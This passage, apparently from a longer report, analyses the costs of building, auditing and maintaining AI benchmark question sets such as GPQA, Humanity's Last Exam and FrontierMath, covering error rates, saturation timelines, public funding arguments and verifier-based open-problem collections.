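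The organizers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted a question as faulty after a single reviewer's objection. In several cases, one reviewer settled the matter with an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. The organizers also noted that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

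This explains part of the gap, but experts still dispute 18% of the answers. An answer based on unpublished laboratory work is also very expensive to check, because an outsider may have to repeat the experiment.

The organizers also checked each error report from the public by hand, consulting the question's writer where appropriate.

### A full audit of Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution, several AI models attempted the question, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. They found 668 questions sound as published.

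When a question was faulty but repairable, two expert teams each proposed a correction, and an internal expert chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 questions remain uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because checking them needs rarer expertise.

The 1,143 repaired questions include some whose only fault was in the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The score changes give a better estimate of the share whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 percentage points on the text-only questions changed in this way, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26%, of that set. The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining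 two.

One wrong answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question asked what share of words is accepted if both models are the same. The reference answer was slightly under 100%, because of small numerical differences in the hardware, but the correct answer in theory is exactly 100%. A specialist could probably have caught this within five minutes, but many other errors would have taken longer.

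The audit would have been expensive to commission. If the first expert review took one hour per question and each of the two repairs took another hour, the experts' time would cost:

**(2,500 × $100) + (1,143 × 2 × $100) = $478,600**

That is almost as much as HLE's whole prize pool, and it excludes the internal experts and the failed repairs.

The price would also depend on the subject. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first stage, 37% had a wrong answer and few had an uncertain one. In physics, engineering and the humanities, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers were uncertain. A commissioner in those fields may pay for a review and still not know whether the answer is right.

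### How FrontierMath's error rate went from 5% to 42%

When Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath in November 2024, they reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. They considered this rate comparable to those of other major question sets, and planned more expert review and larger bounties for reported errors.

The technical report describes a second review of 35 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru. Two had wrong reference answers, six lacked necessary assumptions, and two were too easy to guess. The wrong answers alone give an error rate of 6%, close to the announced rate. Counting the problems that lacked assumptions raises it to 23%, if none of them also had wrong answers. The announced rate may therefore have left out faults that reviewers thought minor.

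*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) put the original estimate of FrontierMath's error rate at 7%. It defined an error as a fatal ambiguity in the problem, or a fault in the answer key or the program that marks answers. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems at the time, but used 10% as a conservative figure.

Epoch AI corrected errors one by one as they were found. In January 2026, it fixed one Tier 4 problem's grader and another's wording, then gave five versions of OpenAI's models credit for answers they had already submitted. It also had to rerun the reworded problem on every model with a Tier 4 score above 10%. One of the public problems was also misstated, so several models solved it correctly as written but didn't match the reference answer.

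Epoch AI announced the first flags from the later AI-assisted audit on May 11, 2026. It believed most of them were valid but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores. It released version 2 on June 12.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share changed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
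| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, so at least 30 of the 147 problems that Epoch AI changed or removed were not among those flagged as fatally wrong in May. The review may have flagged more problems after that, or the mathematicians may have found other faults while checking.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", which is consistent with more than nine in ten of the faulty problems being able to stay in the set after a correction. For example, a missing condition can change the answer even if the mathematical idea is sound.

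Finding two faulty problems in a random sample of 35 is consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 19%. That is still far below 42%, so the early sample's small size doesn't explain the gap between the estimates. The second reviewers must have missed many errors or defined errors more narrowly.

The table below compares the three sets. The figures for FrontierMath's reviews assume one to four hours per problem, as in the earlier calculation based on writers' flat pay.

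| Set | Checks of each question | Cost at $100 an hour | Faults or disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, before filtering | Two expert attempts | $50 | Up to about 26% |
| HLE | One to three short reviews | $5–25 | 15% (organizers), about 26% (*HLE-Verified*) |
| FrontierMath | Review by another mathematician | $100–400 | 42% |

FrontierMath probably spent the most on checking each question and still had the highest error rate. The error rates aren't fully comparable, but harder questions give writers more chances to make mistakes that reviewers will have trouble finding. A review budget that worked for graduate-level questions may therefore not be enough for research-level ones.

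### Why a check can take as long as a solution

Careful reading catches only some kinds of error. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician with PhD-level training read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), many of them to repair formatting or add missing information, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary marking because, for example, they asked for a proof or an estimate. The revised set is called Omni-MATH-2.

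This kind of audit is cheap. If each problem took two minutes to read, reading every problem twice would have taken about 295 hours and cost $29,500 at $100 an hour, or less than $7 per problem. Solving each problem independently in half an hour would have cost $221,400 at the same rate.

But the audit didn't check whether the reference answers were right, and some were wrong. The team later compared two AI judges, models used to check whether an answer matches the reference answer. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges gave different verdicts on GPT-5's answers. Fourteen of the 100 involved errors in the question set. Eleven had wrong or incomplete reference answers, and three had problem statements whose ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve the problem.

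One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 had given a general formula that covers every solution. A reviewer who only checked that the four listed pairs work would have missed the error.

The writer's solution to a research-level problem may rest on a false assumption that seems natural to anyone who reads it, so a reviewer who follows the solution line by line can make the same mistake. The safest check is to derive the answer again without looking at the solution. For a FrontierMath problem, this can take hours or days.

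Even checking a complete written argument is slow. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two intensive days to grade AI answers to research-level problems. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof for a journal takes half a year or more. The Harvard graders accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, and some answers were borderline.

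An independent solution that differs from the writer's also doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Suppose 5% of questions have faulty reference answers and an expert solves 90% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, the expert will disagree with about 15 reference answers, and someone has to pay for the discussion of all 15, even though only five are wrong.

### The cost per sound question

If a commissioner pays $1,000 per question and 42% of the questions are faulty, each sound question costs:

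**$1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.42) = $1,724**

The bounty for Tier 4 was $7,500 per problem, and 38% of the problems were faulty, so the price per sound problem before repair would be about $12,100. Version 2 kept 43 of the 50 problems, so the bounties come to $8,720 per remaining problem, plus the cost of the audit.

Another independent check can lower the price only if it is cheap enough. The table below starts with 100 questions at $1,000 each, of which 42 are faulty. Experts earn $125 an hour, each repair takes two hours, and nine in ten repairs succeed. We assume experts find half of the faults by reading each question for an hour, and all of them by spending a full day solving each question independently. In the last row, AI review costs $50 per question and flags 42 questions, 35 of them correctly. An expert then spends half a day on each flagged question.

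| Extra check | Cost of checks and repairs | Sound questions | Faulty questions left | Cost per sound question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 58 | 42 | $1,724 |
| One hour's reading | $17,750 | 76.9 | 21 | $1,531 |
| Full day's independent solution | $110,500 | 95.8 | 0 | $2,197 |
| AI review, then half a day per flag | $34,750 | 89.5 | 7 | $1,506 |

Solving every question independently costs more per sound question than not checking. It would pay for itself only if each check cost less than about $550, or a little over four hours of the expert's time. But this comparison understates the value of the full-day check, because without any check the commissioner doesn't know which 58 of the 100 questions are sound and has to use them all.

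Whether a check is worth paying for depends heavily on how many errors the commissioner expects. If only 5% of the questions were faulty, as Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, each sound question would cost $1,053 without a check. A perfect check would lower the cost per sound question only if it cost less than about $35. On that estimate, there was little financial reason to pay for full independent solutions to the FrontierMath problems. At $1,000 each, solutions to all 350 problems would have cost $350,000, more than the highest estimate of $300,000 for the question payments on Tiers 1 to 3.

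A commissioner should measure the error rate early. Paying experts $1,000 per question to solve a random sample of 30 would cost $30,000. If 42% of the full set were faulty, the experts would find about 13 faulty questions on average, enough to justify checking the rest.

### What AI review changes

AI models can attempt every question several times for far less than an expert's daily fee. If several runs agree with each other but not with the reference answer, an expert has good reason to look at that question first. A model can also point to a specific fault, which is often much quicker to confirm than to find. In the Omni-MATH example, anyone can check the missing pair in a few seconds.

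This works only if models can solve the questions. Suppose again that 42 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and that a model never gives one of those wrong answers. If it solves 2% of the questions whose reference answers are right, it will disagree with about 99 of the 100 reference answers, and the disagreements will barely help locate the errors. If it solves 87% of those questions, it will disagree with about 50 reference answers, of which 85% will be wrong.

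The 2% and 87% roughly match the best scores on FrontierMath at its release and in June 2026, when Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. The 2026 review that found errors would therefore have been of little use when the set was new. Anyone commissioning questions that no current model can solve still has to pay people to check them, and can run a cheaper AI audit later.

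Experts also have to confirm what the models find, because a model may misread a question or rely on a published result that later work has overturned. FutureHouse's mostly AI-based audit disputed about 29% of HLE's biology and chemistry answers, while the organizers' review, which used several reviewers, disputed about 18%. Zhai and colleagues used models to attempt questions and suggest repairs, but left the final decisions to experts.

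If an expert checks only flagged questions, errors that the models share with the question writer will remain. These errors raise the models' scores, so correcting only the ones that lower scores may make the set slightly too favorable to the models. Paying an expert to solve a few dozen unflagged questions would show whether this bias matters.

Models' confidence may be another cheap way to find faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their answers, before and after experts repaired faulty problem statements. Average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points after the repairs, depending on the model. The change is too small to prove that a particular question is wrong, but confidence could help reviewers decide which questions to check first.

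Using an AI model to review the reference solutions to a private question set exposes the solutions as well as the questions, whereas an ordinary test exposes only the questions. A commissioner who wants to keep the solutions from an AI company would need either a model that runs on the commissioner's own computers or a contract that stops the company from storing or using the data.

Demand for such audits seems to be growing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced an Epoch AI initiative to audit benchmarks in October, four months after the FrontierMath correction.

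### What errors do to scores

Rein argues that a set with errors can still be useful. If 26% of the questions are faulty, scores up to 74% still show how well models answer the sound ones. Above that level, a model can improve only by giving the answers that the writers wrongly expected. This argument assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to give the expected answers to the faulty ones.

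The relationship is:

**reported score = (sound share × score on sound questions) + (faulty share × rate of matching faulty answers)**

FrontierMath supports the argument in part. Epoch AI found that the models' rankings were similar on version 2, so a developer who had used the old version to choose the stronger of two models would usually have chosen correctly. But every model's score rose. Because 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were faulty, a model that solved every sound problem and matched no faulty answer would have scored only 57% on those tiers of the old version.

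In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once by at least one model, and estimated that repeated attempts would raise the figure to no more than 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond current models. The later error rate would leave few or no problems that were simply too hard. This suggests that Epoch AI mistook many faulty problems for hard ones, though it doesn't prove that the models could already solve every sound problem, because some faulty problems may still have had solvable statements and correct answers.

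HLE allows a closer test because Zhai and colleagues report scores before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Original set | Corrected set | Faulty questions, before repair | Same questions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
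| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Correcting the questions changed the gaps between models, but no model overtook another, although a tie between two of them disappeared. Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 15.5 points on the original set and by 11.8 on the corrected one. Much of its extra lead on the original set came from the faulty questions, where it scored 19.0% and DeepSeek scored 7.9%. After the repairs, the two models scored within 1.5 points of each other on those questions.

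The stronger models may have been better at guessing what a writer meant, as Rein predicted. They may also have memorized some of the faulty answers, because HLE's questions and answers have been public since early 2025. Either way, the errors already affected comparisons at scores of 20% to 40%, well below the ceiling.

Marking errors can also change rankings. When Ballon and colleagues replaced Omni-MATH's original AI judge with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place among five models. On the hardest problems, the choice of judge changed one model's score by 12 percentage points. Excluding cases that involved errors in the set itself, the original judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements that the mathematicians examined, usually because it failed to recognize that two forms of an answer were equivalent. An audit of only the questions and reference answers would miss these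 marking errors, so the budget should also include a check of the judge's decisions.

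## How long a set stays useful and what replacing it costs

Whatever a commissioner spends on writing, checking and repairing questions buys only a limited period of use. A set's useful life is the time between its release and its saturation. Dividing the spending by the useful life gives a monthly price:

**cost per month of use = total spending ÷ months of useful life**

### How fast scores rose

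| Set | Early score | In 2025 | Latest score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 51% (July 2024) | 87% (July) | 96% |
| HLE, without tools | under 10% (January 2025) | 25% (August) | 55% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | under 2% (November 2024) | 41% (December) | 94% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 6% (July 2025) | 13% (October) | 98% |

Epoch AI measured the first two GPQA scores, 51% for Mistral Large, which was not the strongest model of its time, and 87% for Grok 4. Developers had published their own scores for seven models in the comparison, and these were close to Epoch AI's, so the history doesn't depend much on who ran the test. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Rein could only place the share of sound Diamond questions between 74% and 100%. A score of 96% suggests that the true share is near the top of that range, unless models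 have memorized some of the writers' wrong answers.

HLE, the set by Phan and colleagues, still separates the best models. On its leaderboard, the top model scores 54.8% and the next 46.5%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Models that can use tools such as web search do better, and OpenAI lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Scores have less room to rise than these figures suggest, because experts dispute between 15% and 26% of the reference answers. A model that solved every sound question and matched no faulty answer would score 74% to 85%. The best score without tools rose by about 2.3 points a month from August 2025. If scores with tools rise at the same pace, the best will reach 74% in about four months and 85% in about nine.

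Scores on FrontierMath seemed to stall before they rose. OpenAI reported 25% for o3 a month after the set was announced, and GPT-5 solved only 29% of Tiers 1 to 3 in one try ten months later, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in early 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a score of 94% for September.

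Part of the last jump came from the June 2026 correction, which raised every model's score. Because 43% of the original problems in these tiers were faulty, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% may already have been close to the highest possible score. Claude Fable 5 could solve 87% of the corrected version when Epoch AI released it, so the audit came too late to add more than about three months of use.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which is 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 problems. With so few problems, a gap of four could be due to chance.

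Forecasts of these scores have been unreliable. The median forecast of the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, almost exactly right, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* But in August 2025, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% only in 2030. In spring 2026, the set's makers expected it to be saturated within a year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, but saturation took only about half a year.

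Todd thinks he went wrong partly by underrating small gains at low scores. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. By that reasoning, a set on which the best model scores 6% is only four doublings from 96%. The top score on Tier 4 made those four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months. Questions hard enough that the best model scored only 1.5% at release would add two doublings, or about seven months. This estimate is rough at best, since it relies on one small set whose score also rose through corrections.

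### What a month of use costs

GPQA shows how much the monthly price depends on the chosen end date. The table divides its $120,000 by the months since November 2023.

| End of useful life | Reason for choosing it | Months | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 scores 87% | 20 | $6,000 |
| December 2025 | Burnham's date for real saturation | 25 | $4,800 |
| Early May 2026 | Epoch AI calls the set "clearly saturated" | 29 | $4,100 |
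| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 96% | 34 | $3,500 |

Burnham gave his date, the winter of 2025, on Epoch AI's podcast. The May verdict comes from Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Choosing one date over the other changes the price by less than a fifth. The price depends more on which costs the total includes. Adding the $100,000 assumed earlier for a year of Rein's salary would raise the 29-month figure from $4,100 to $7,600.

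The next table applies the same division to the other sets, assuming that FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 and Tier 4 were saturated in September 2026 and that HLE was still in use in December.

| Set | Spending counted | Months | Cost per month | Per question per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | $120,000 for writing and checking | 29 | $4,100 | $9 |
| HLE | $500,000 in prizes | 22 so far | $22,700 | $9 |
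| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | $90,000–300,000 in question payments | 22 | $4,100–13,600 | $14–45 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Up to $375,000 in rewards | 14 | $26,800 | $536 |

The longer HLE stays useful, the less its prize money costs per month of use. If the set lasts another four to nine months, that cost will be between $16,000 and $19,000 a month. HLE's figure matches GPQA's $9 per question only because it leaves out the reviewers' pay.

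A set can also be too hard to be useful at first. o4-mini scored 6% on Tier 4 by solving three problems, which gives little basis for comparing models. If Tier 4 became useful in October 2025, when Epoch AI measured GPT-5 Pro's score at 13%, it stayed useful for 11 months and cost $34,100 for each useful month.

Taking longer to build a set also shortens its useful life. Suppose models will master questions of a certain difficulty in 24 months. A $300,000 set that takes six months to build will be useful for 18 months, at a cost of about $16,700 a month. If it takes a year to build, it will be useful for 12 months, at $25,000 a month. The commissioner could pay up to $450,000 for the six-month project before its monthly cost exceeded that of the slower one.

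Extra writers can speed up drafting, but not the steps that one person has to do. Tom Adamczewski, who builds sets at Epoch AI, guesses that AI tools double his speed, though he is very unsure. Burnham recommends releasing a few of the hardest planned questions early. If models solve them, the commissioner can stop before paying for the rest.

A saturated set still has some value. Burnham argues that even a set that models solve on its release day is informative, because people learn that models can do that kind of task.

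### Why a question stops separating models

Esposito and Zhang describe the rise and fall of a question's usefulness with a formula:

**d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)**

The result, *d*, measures how well the question separates the best models. θ is the question's difficulty, and *c* is the capability of the best current models on the same scale. φ is a function that peaks when θ and *c* are equal and falls off on either side, because a question that every model solves, or none does, is of little use. *z* measures exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. Exposure is the extent to which the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to questions of its type.

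The paper doesn't specify φ, so suppose for illustration that it is 1 at its peak and 0.5 when difficulty and capability are one unit apart. An unexposed question of difficulty 5 then has a *d* of 0.5 when the best models' capability is 4, 1 when it is 5, and 0.5 when it is 6. If the question has leaked by the time capability reaches 6, and *z* is 0.4, *d* is instead 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

The set's validity, *B*, is the sum of *d* over all the questions, weighted by importance. In the model, a system's score is its true quality plus a systematic bias, such as inflation from leaked questions, plus random noise divided by *B*. When validity halves, the noise doubles, so a typical random error of two points becomes four.

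Validity then changes over time:

**next period's *B* = (1 − δ) × *B* + *A***

δ is the share of validity that the set loses in each period, and it grows with the models' capability and with exposure. *A* is the validity that new work adds. It depends on money, access to top experts and how accountable the set's owner is. If a set lost 5% a month and nobody renewed it, 54% of its validity would remain after a year. To keep validity constant, the owner has to add as much each month as the set loses.

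HLE's organizers have begun to renew their set in this way. In September 2026, they replaced some of the easy questions in HLE-Rolling with harder ones from their private reserve. They had already used a backup pool in 2025 to replace questions whose answers were easy to find online. A reserve saves the cost of a new call for questions and keeps *z* low, but models keep improving, so private questions that were hard in 2024 may be easy by the time the organizers need them.

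Replacing a set costs much more if the new problems have to be much harder than the old ones. Replacing the 300 problems in FrontierMath's base set evenly over 22 months would take about 14 new problems a month, or about $13,600 a month at $1,000 each. Maintaining a set of 300 problems as hard as Tier 4's, each lasting 14 months, would take about 21 new problems a month, or about $161,000 a month at $7,500 each.

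Keeping a question set private extends its useful life only if exposure is what makes it obsolete. For FrontierMath, model capability seems to have mattered more. The set was almost entirely private, yet Tiers 1 to 3 saturated in 22 months, while the public GPQA set lasted 29. OpenAI had most of the solutions and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 Tier 4 problems. In an earlier Epoch AI test, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% on those it had. But on Tiers 1 to 3, where Epoch AI had withheld only some solutions, the model scored 42% on the problems with withheld solutions and 52% on the others.

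Esposito and Zhang still recommend keeping current questions private and publishing everything else, including who writes the questions, how the owner tests for leaks and when it retires old questions. This would let outsiders judge whether a set is trustworthy without raising *z*. But outsiders can't report errors in questions they can't see, and FrontierMath went a year and a half with errors in 42% of its problems.

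### Whether each replacement costs more than the last

Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacement cost rises convexly, so each further step in difficulty adds more to the price than the last. They write *C*(θ) for the lowest cost of producing a question of difficulty θ. A useful question's difficulty must be close to the models' capability, *c*, so a new one costs about *C*(*c*).

The cost rises with capability if the slope of this curve, *C*′, is positive. It rises convexly, by more at each step, if *C*″ is also positive. If *C*(θ) were $100 × θ², for example, questions of difficulty 1, 2 and 3 would cost $100, $400 and $900, so the first step would add $300 and the second $500.

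The paper assumes that *C*′ and *C*″ are positive, so it doesn't show that the cost is convex. It also states the conditions inconsistently. Its formal proposition requires *C*″ > 0 for a rising cost and *C*‴ > 0 for a convex one, while its discussion requires only *C*″ > 0 for convexity. The discussion is right, and the proposition's conditions are the ones for the slope of the cost curve to be rising and convex.

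The difficulty scale θ also has no natural unit. Stretching or compressing it can turn a cost curve into a straight line, so convexity means little until someone defines how to measure difficulty. Even then, a cost that is convex in difficulty would accelerate over time only if models kept improving quickly enough.

Esposito and Zhang's evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour for AI work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. It remained large after also controlling for the time each task took.

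The data come from micro1, a company that sells expert labor to AI developers and benefits if customers believe top experts are scarce. The wage study behind the figures was an unfinished manuscript when the paper appeared. The tasks include AI training as well as evaluation, so the premium is not specific to writing test questions.

Even if the premium is accurate, it is much smaller than the rise in question prices. It would raise an expert's pay from $100 an hour for the easiest tasks to about $128 for the hardest, while Tier 4's $7,500 per problem is 28 times GPQA's $268 per question.

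Most of that increase comes from longer working time. At $100 an hour, GPQA's $268 pays for about 2.7 hours of work, including checks. The Berkeley meeting took six eight-hour days of work for each Tier 4 problem that qualified, at $156 an hour. Working time therefore grew about 18-fold, while hourly pay rose by about half. If the mathematicians also spent three days preparing, they earned less per hour than GPQA's experts. Part of the extra time went into problems that failed to qualify because o4-mini solved them. Such failures can raise the price even if experts are no scarcer and drafts take no longer to write, as the formula for surviving drafts showed.

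The prices are too few and too different to show how the price of a question changes with its difficulty. GPQA paid for time and included checks. HLE averaged $200 per question for harder questions because the chance of a prize or authorship attracted writers who ended up earning nothing. FrontierMath paid a piece rate and then a bounty. The sets also cover different fields, and nobody has rated their difficulty on a common scale.

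Suppose someone assigns difficulty scores of 1 to GPQA, 2 to FrontierMath's base set and 3 to Tier 4, and prices the base set at $650, the midpoint of its rates. The price then rises by $382 from GPQA to the base set and by $6,850 from the base set to Tier 4, so the curve of price against difficulty looks very convex. If Tier 4 scores 20 instead of 3, the same three prices lie almost exactly on a straight line.

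The fairest comparison is within FrontierMath, where the field and the organizer stayed the same. The price per problem rose from at most $1,000 to $7,500 in less than a year. But allowing for problems that failed, writers could expect about $2,500 for each one they brought to Berkeley, 2.5 times the old maximum. A commissioner can reasonably expect the next set to cost more than the last, but can't estimate the increase from these figures.

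### Who has a reason to pay

Burnham suggests measuring spending on question sets as a share of AI companies' revenue. Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. Renewing 300 Tier 4-level problems at $161,000 a month would cost about $1.9 million a year, or 0.002% of that revenue. The industry can easily afford this, but any one funder may benefit too little to pay for it.

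Esposito and Zhang argue that a question set used as a public standard is a public good. One laboratory's use of it doesn't make it less useful to others, and the owner can't charge everyone who learns from the scores, including regulators, customers and rival developers. If the producer captures only a share of the total benefit, it will stop spending too early.

Suppose the first $100,000 spent on a set brings society $500,000 in benefits, the second $250,000, the third $125,000 and the fourth $60,000. Society gains from spending the first $300,000, since each $100,000 brings more than $100,000 in benefits. A producer that captures 30% of the benefit would stop after the first $100,000, because it would receive $150,000 from that spending but $75,000 from the next $100,000. Esposito and Zhang have no estimate of α, the share the producer captures, and list measuring it among the open questions.

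One proposal is for publicly funded institutes, modeled on those that maintain measurement standards, to write and renew the questions. The institutes would need to be legally independent of AI companies, since a company that influences a set can favor questions that suit its own models.

The main reply to this argument is that developers also buy private sets for their own use, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. The buyer of such a set captures much of its value, so α may be close to 1. Private companies also fund public sets that bring them attention, as Scale AI did with HLE. Adamczewski adds that a team with the only unsaturated set could charge a great deal for it. He therefore thinks the benefits of new sets may keep pace with their costs.

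These purchases weaken the argument that developers spend too little on questions in total, but they don't give outsiders independent evidence. Esposito and Zhang point out that companies' private testing duplicates work. If five developers each buy a $300,000 set, they spend $1.5 million in total and still can't compare their results with one another. The public-good argument is strongest for creating sets that no developer controls and for correcting them.

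### Question costs and the cost of running models

The commissioner pays for the questions once, but everyone who uses the set pays to run models on it. For sets with short written answers, a run costs little compared with writing the questions. The table below uses GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. It assumes 10,000 tokens per answer for GPQA and HLE. For FrontierMath, it uses Epoch AI's limit of one million tokens per problem and prices them all as output, so the true cost would be lower.

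| Set | Cost of questions | Cost of one run | Runs that cost as much as the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | $120,000 | $99 | 1,212 |
| HLE | $500,000 | $1,250 | 400 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | up to $300,000 | up to $14,250 | 21 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | up to $375,000 | up to $2,050 | 183 |

Reasoning models have made test runs much more expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that testing o1 on seven popular sets cost $2,767. The model produced over 44 million tokens, eight times as many as GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

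Tests in which a model acts as an agent, taking many steps toward a goal, can cost even more. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments cost $19,000 or $26,000, depending on the supporting software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At $19,000 a run, a developer would spend $380,000 to test 20 versions of a model, slightly more than all the rewards for Tier 4. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are also making good security sets prohibitively expensive to build.

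Repeated runs raise the cost of testing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Running every test eight times to measure reliability would have cost about $320,000. An evaluator with a fixed budget may have to choose between commissioning new questions and getting more reliable scores on old ones.

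Running fewer questions can save money. On one large collection of conventional tests, researchers cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent tests, the best documented saving is only a factor of two to three and a half. It comes from keeping only the tasks that past models solved 30% to 70% of the time, which Esposito and Zhang's formula would also favor.

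The commissioner can't cut writing costs the same way, because nobody knows which 100 questions will distinguish the models until many models have answered the full set. The most informative questions also change as models improve.

The cost of running a model of a given ability falls quickly, but nobody has shown a similar fall in what experts charge for new questions. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a result that cost $19,000 would cost about $2,100 a year later. But evaluators testing the newest models have to pay the current price, and Cottier expects thorough testing of them to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

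## Using unsolved problems and automatic checking instead

An unsolved problem has no reference answer, so nobody has to write one, correct it or keep it secret. The commissioner instead needs a way to recognize a correct solution. A program can do this for some problems, but others need experts to read the model's answers.

### Programs that recognize a solution

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems. It uses programs called verifiers to check proposed solutions without a reference answer. After a pilot release, Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems in July 2026. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three decides whether they are important enough. Even in the lowest of the collection's four tiers, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

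A verifier is practical when the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem in the collection was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are far too many possible grids to try them all. But a program checking a proposed grid only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows and confirm that each pair agrees in 334 positions, which takes seconds at most.

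According to the change log in Epoch AI's *open problems*, a researcher from Anthropic reported a solution in August 2026 and credited three people and the company's Claude model. Epoch AI provisionally counted the problem as solved by AI. It has also introduced a "human + AI" label for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. A verifier can't determine how much of the work AI did, because it checks only the solution.

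Some verifiers are much more elaborate and run specialized mathematical software. Epoch AI tests them on variants of the problems that have known solutions, and has people and AI models review the code. It doesn't say how much it pays mathematicians for this work and for formulating the problems, which together are the project's main cost.

A company that buys access to the verifiers can check thousands of its own attempts, while anyone else has to email a solution and wait for Epoch AI to run the verifier. At launch, only OpenAI had bought access. A buyer could also train a model against the verifier. Doing this with an ordinary question set would make the score meaningless. A correct solution to an unsolved problem would still be a discovery, but comparing that model with its competitors would no longer be fair.

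Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem and allows up to a million output tokens per attempt. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, the output for all 50 problems would cost at most $10,000.

### What verifiers can't check

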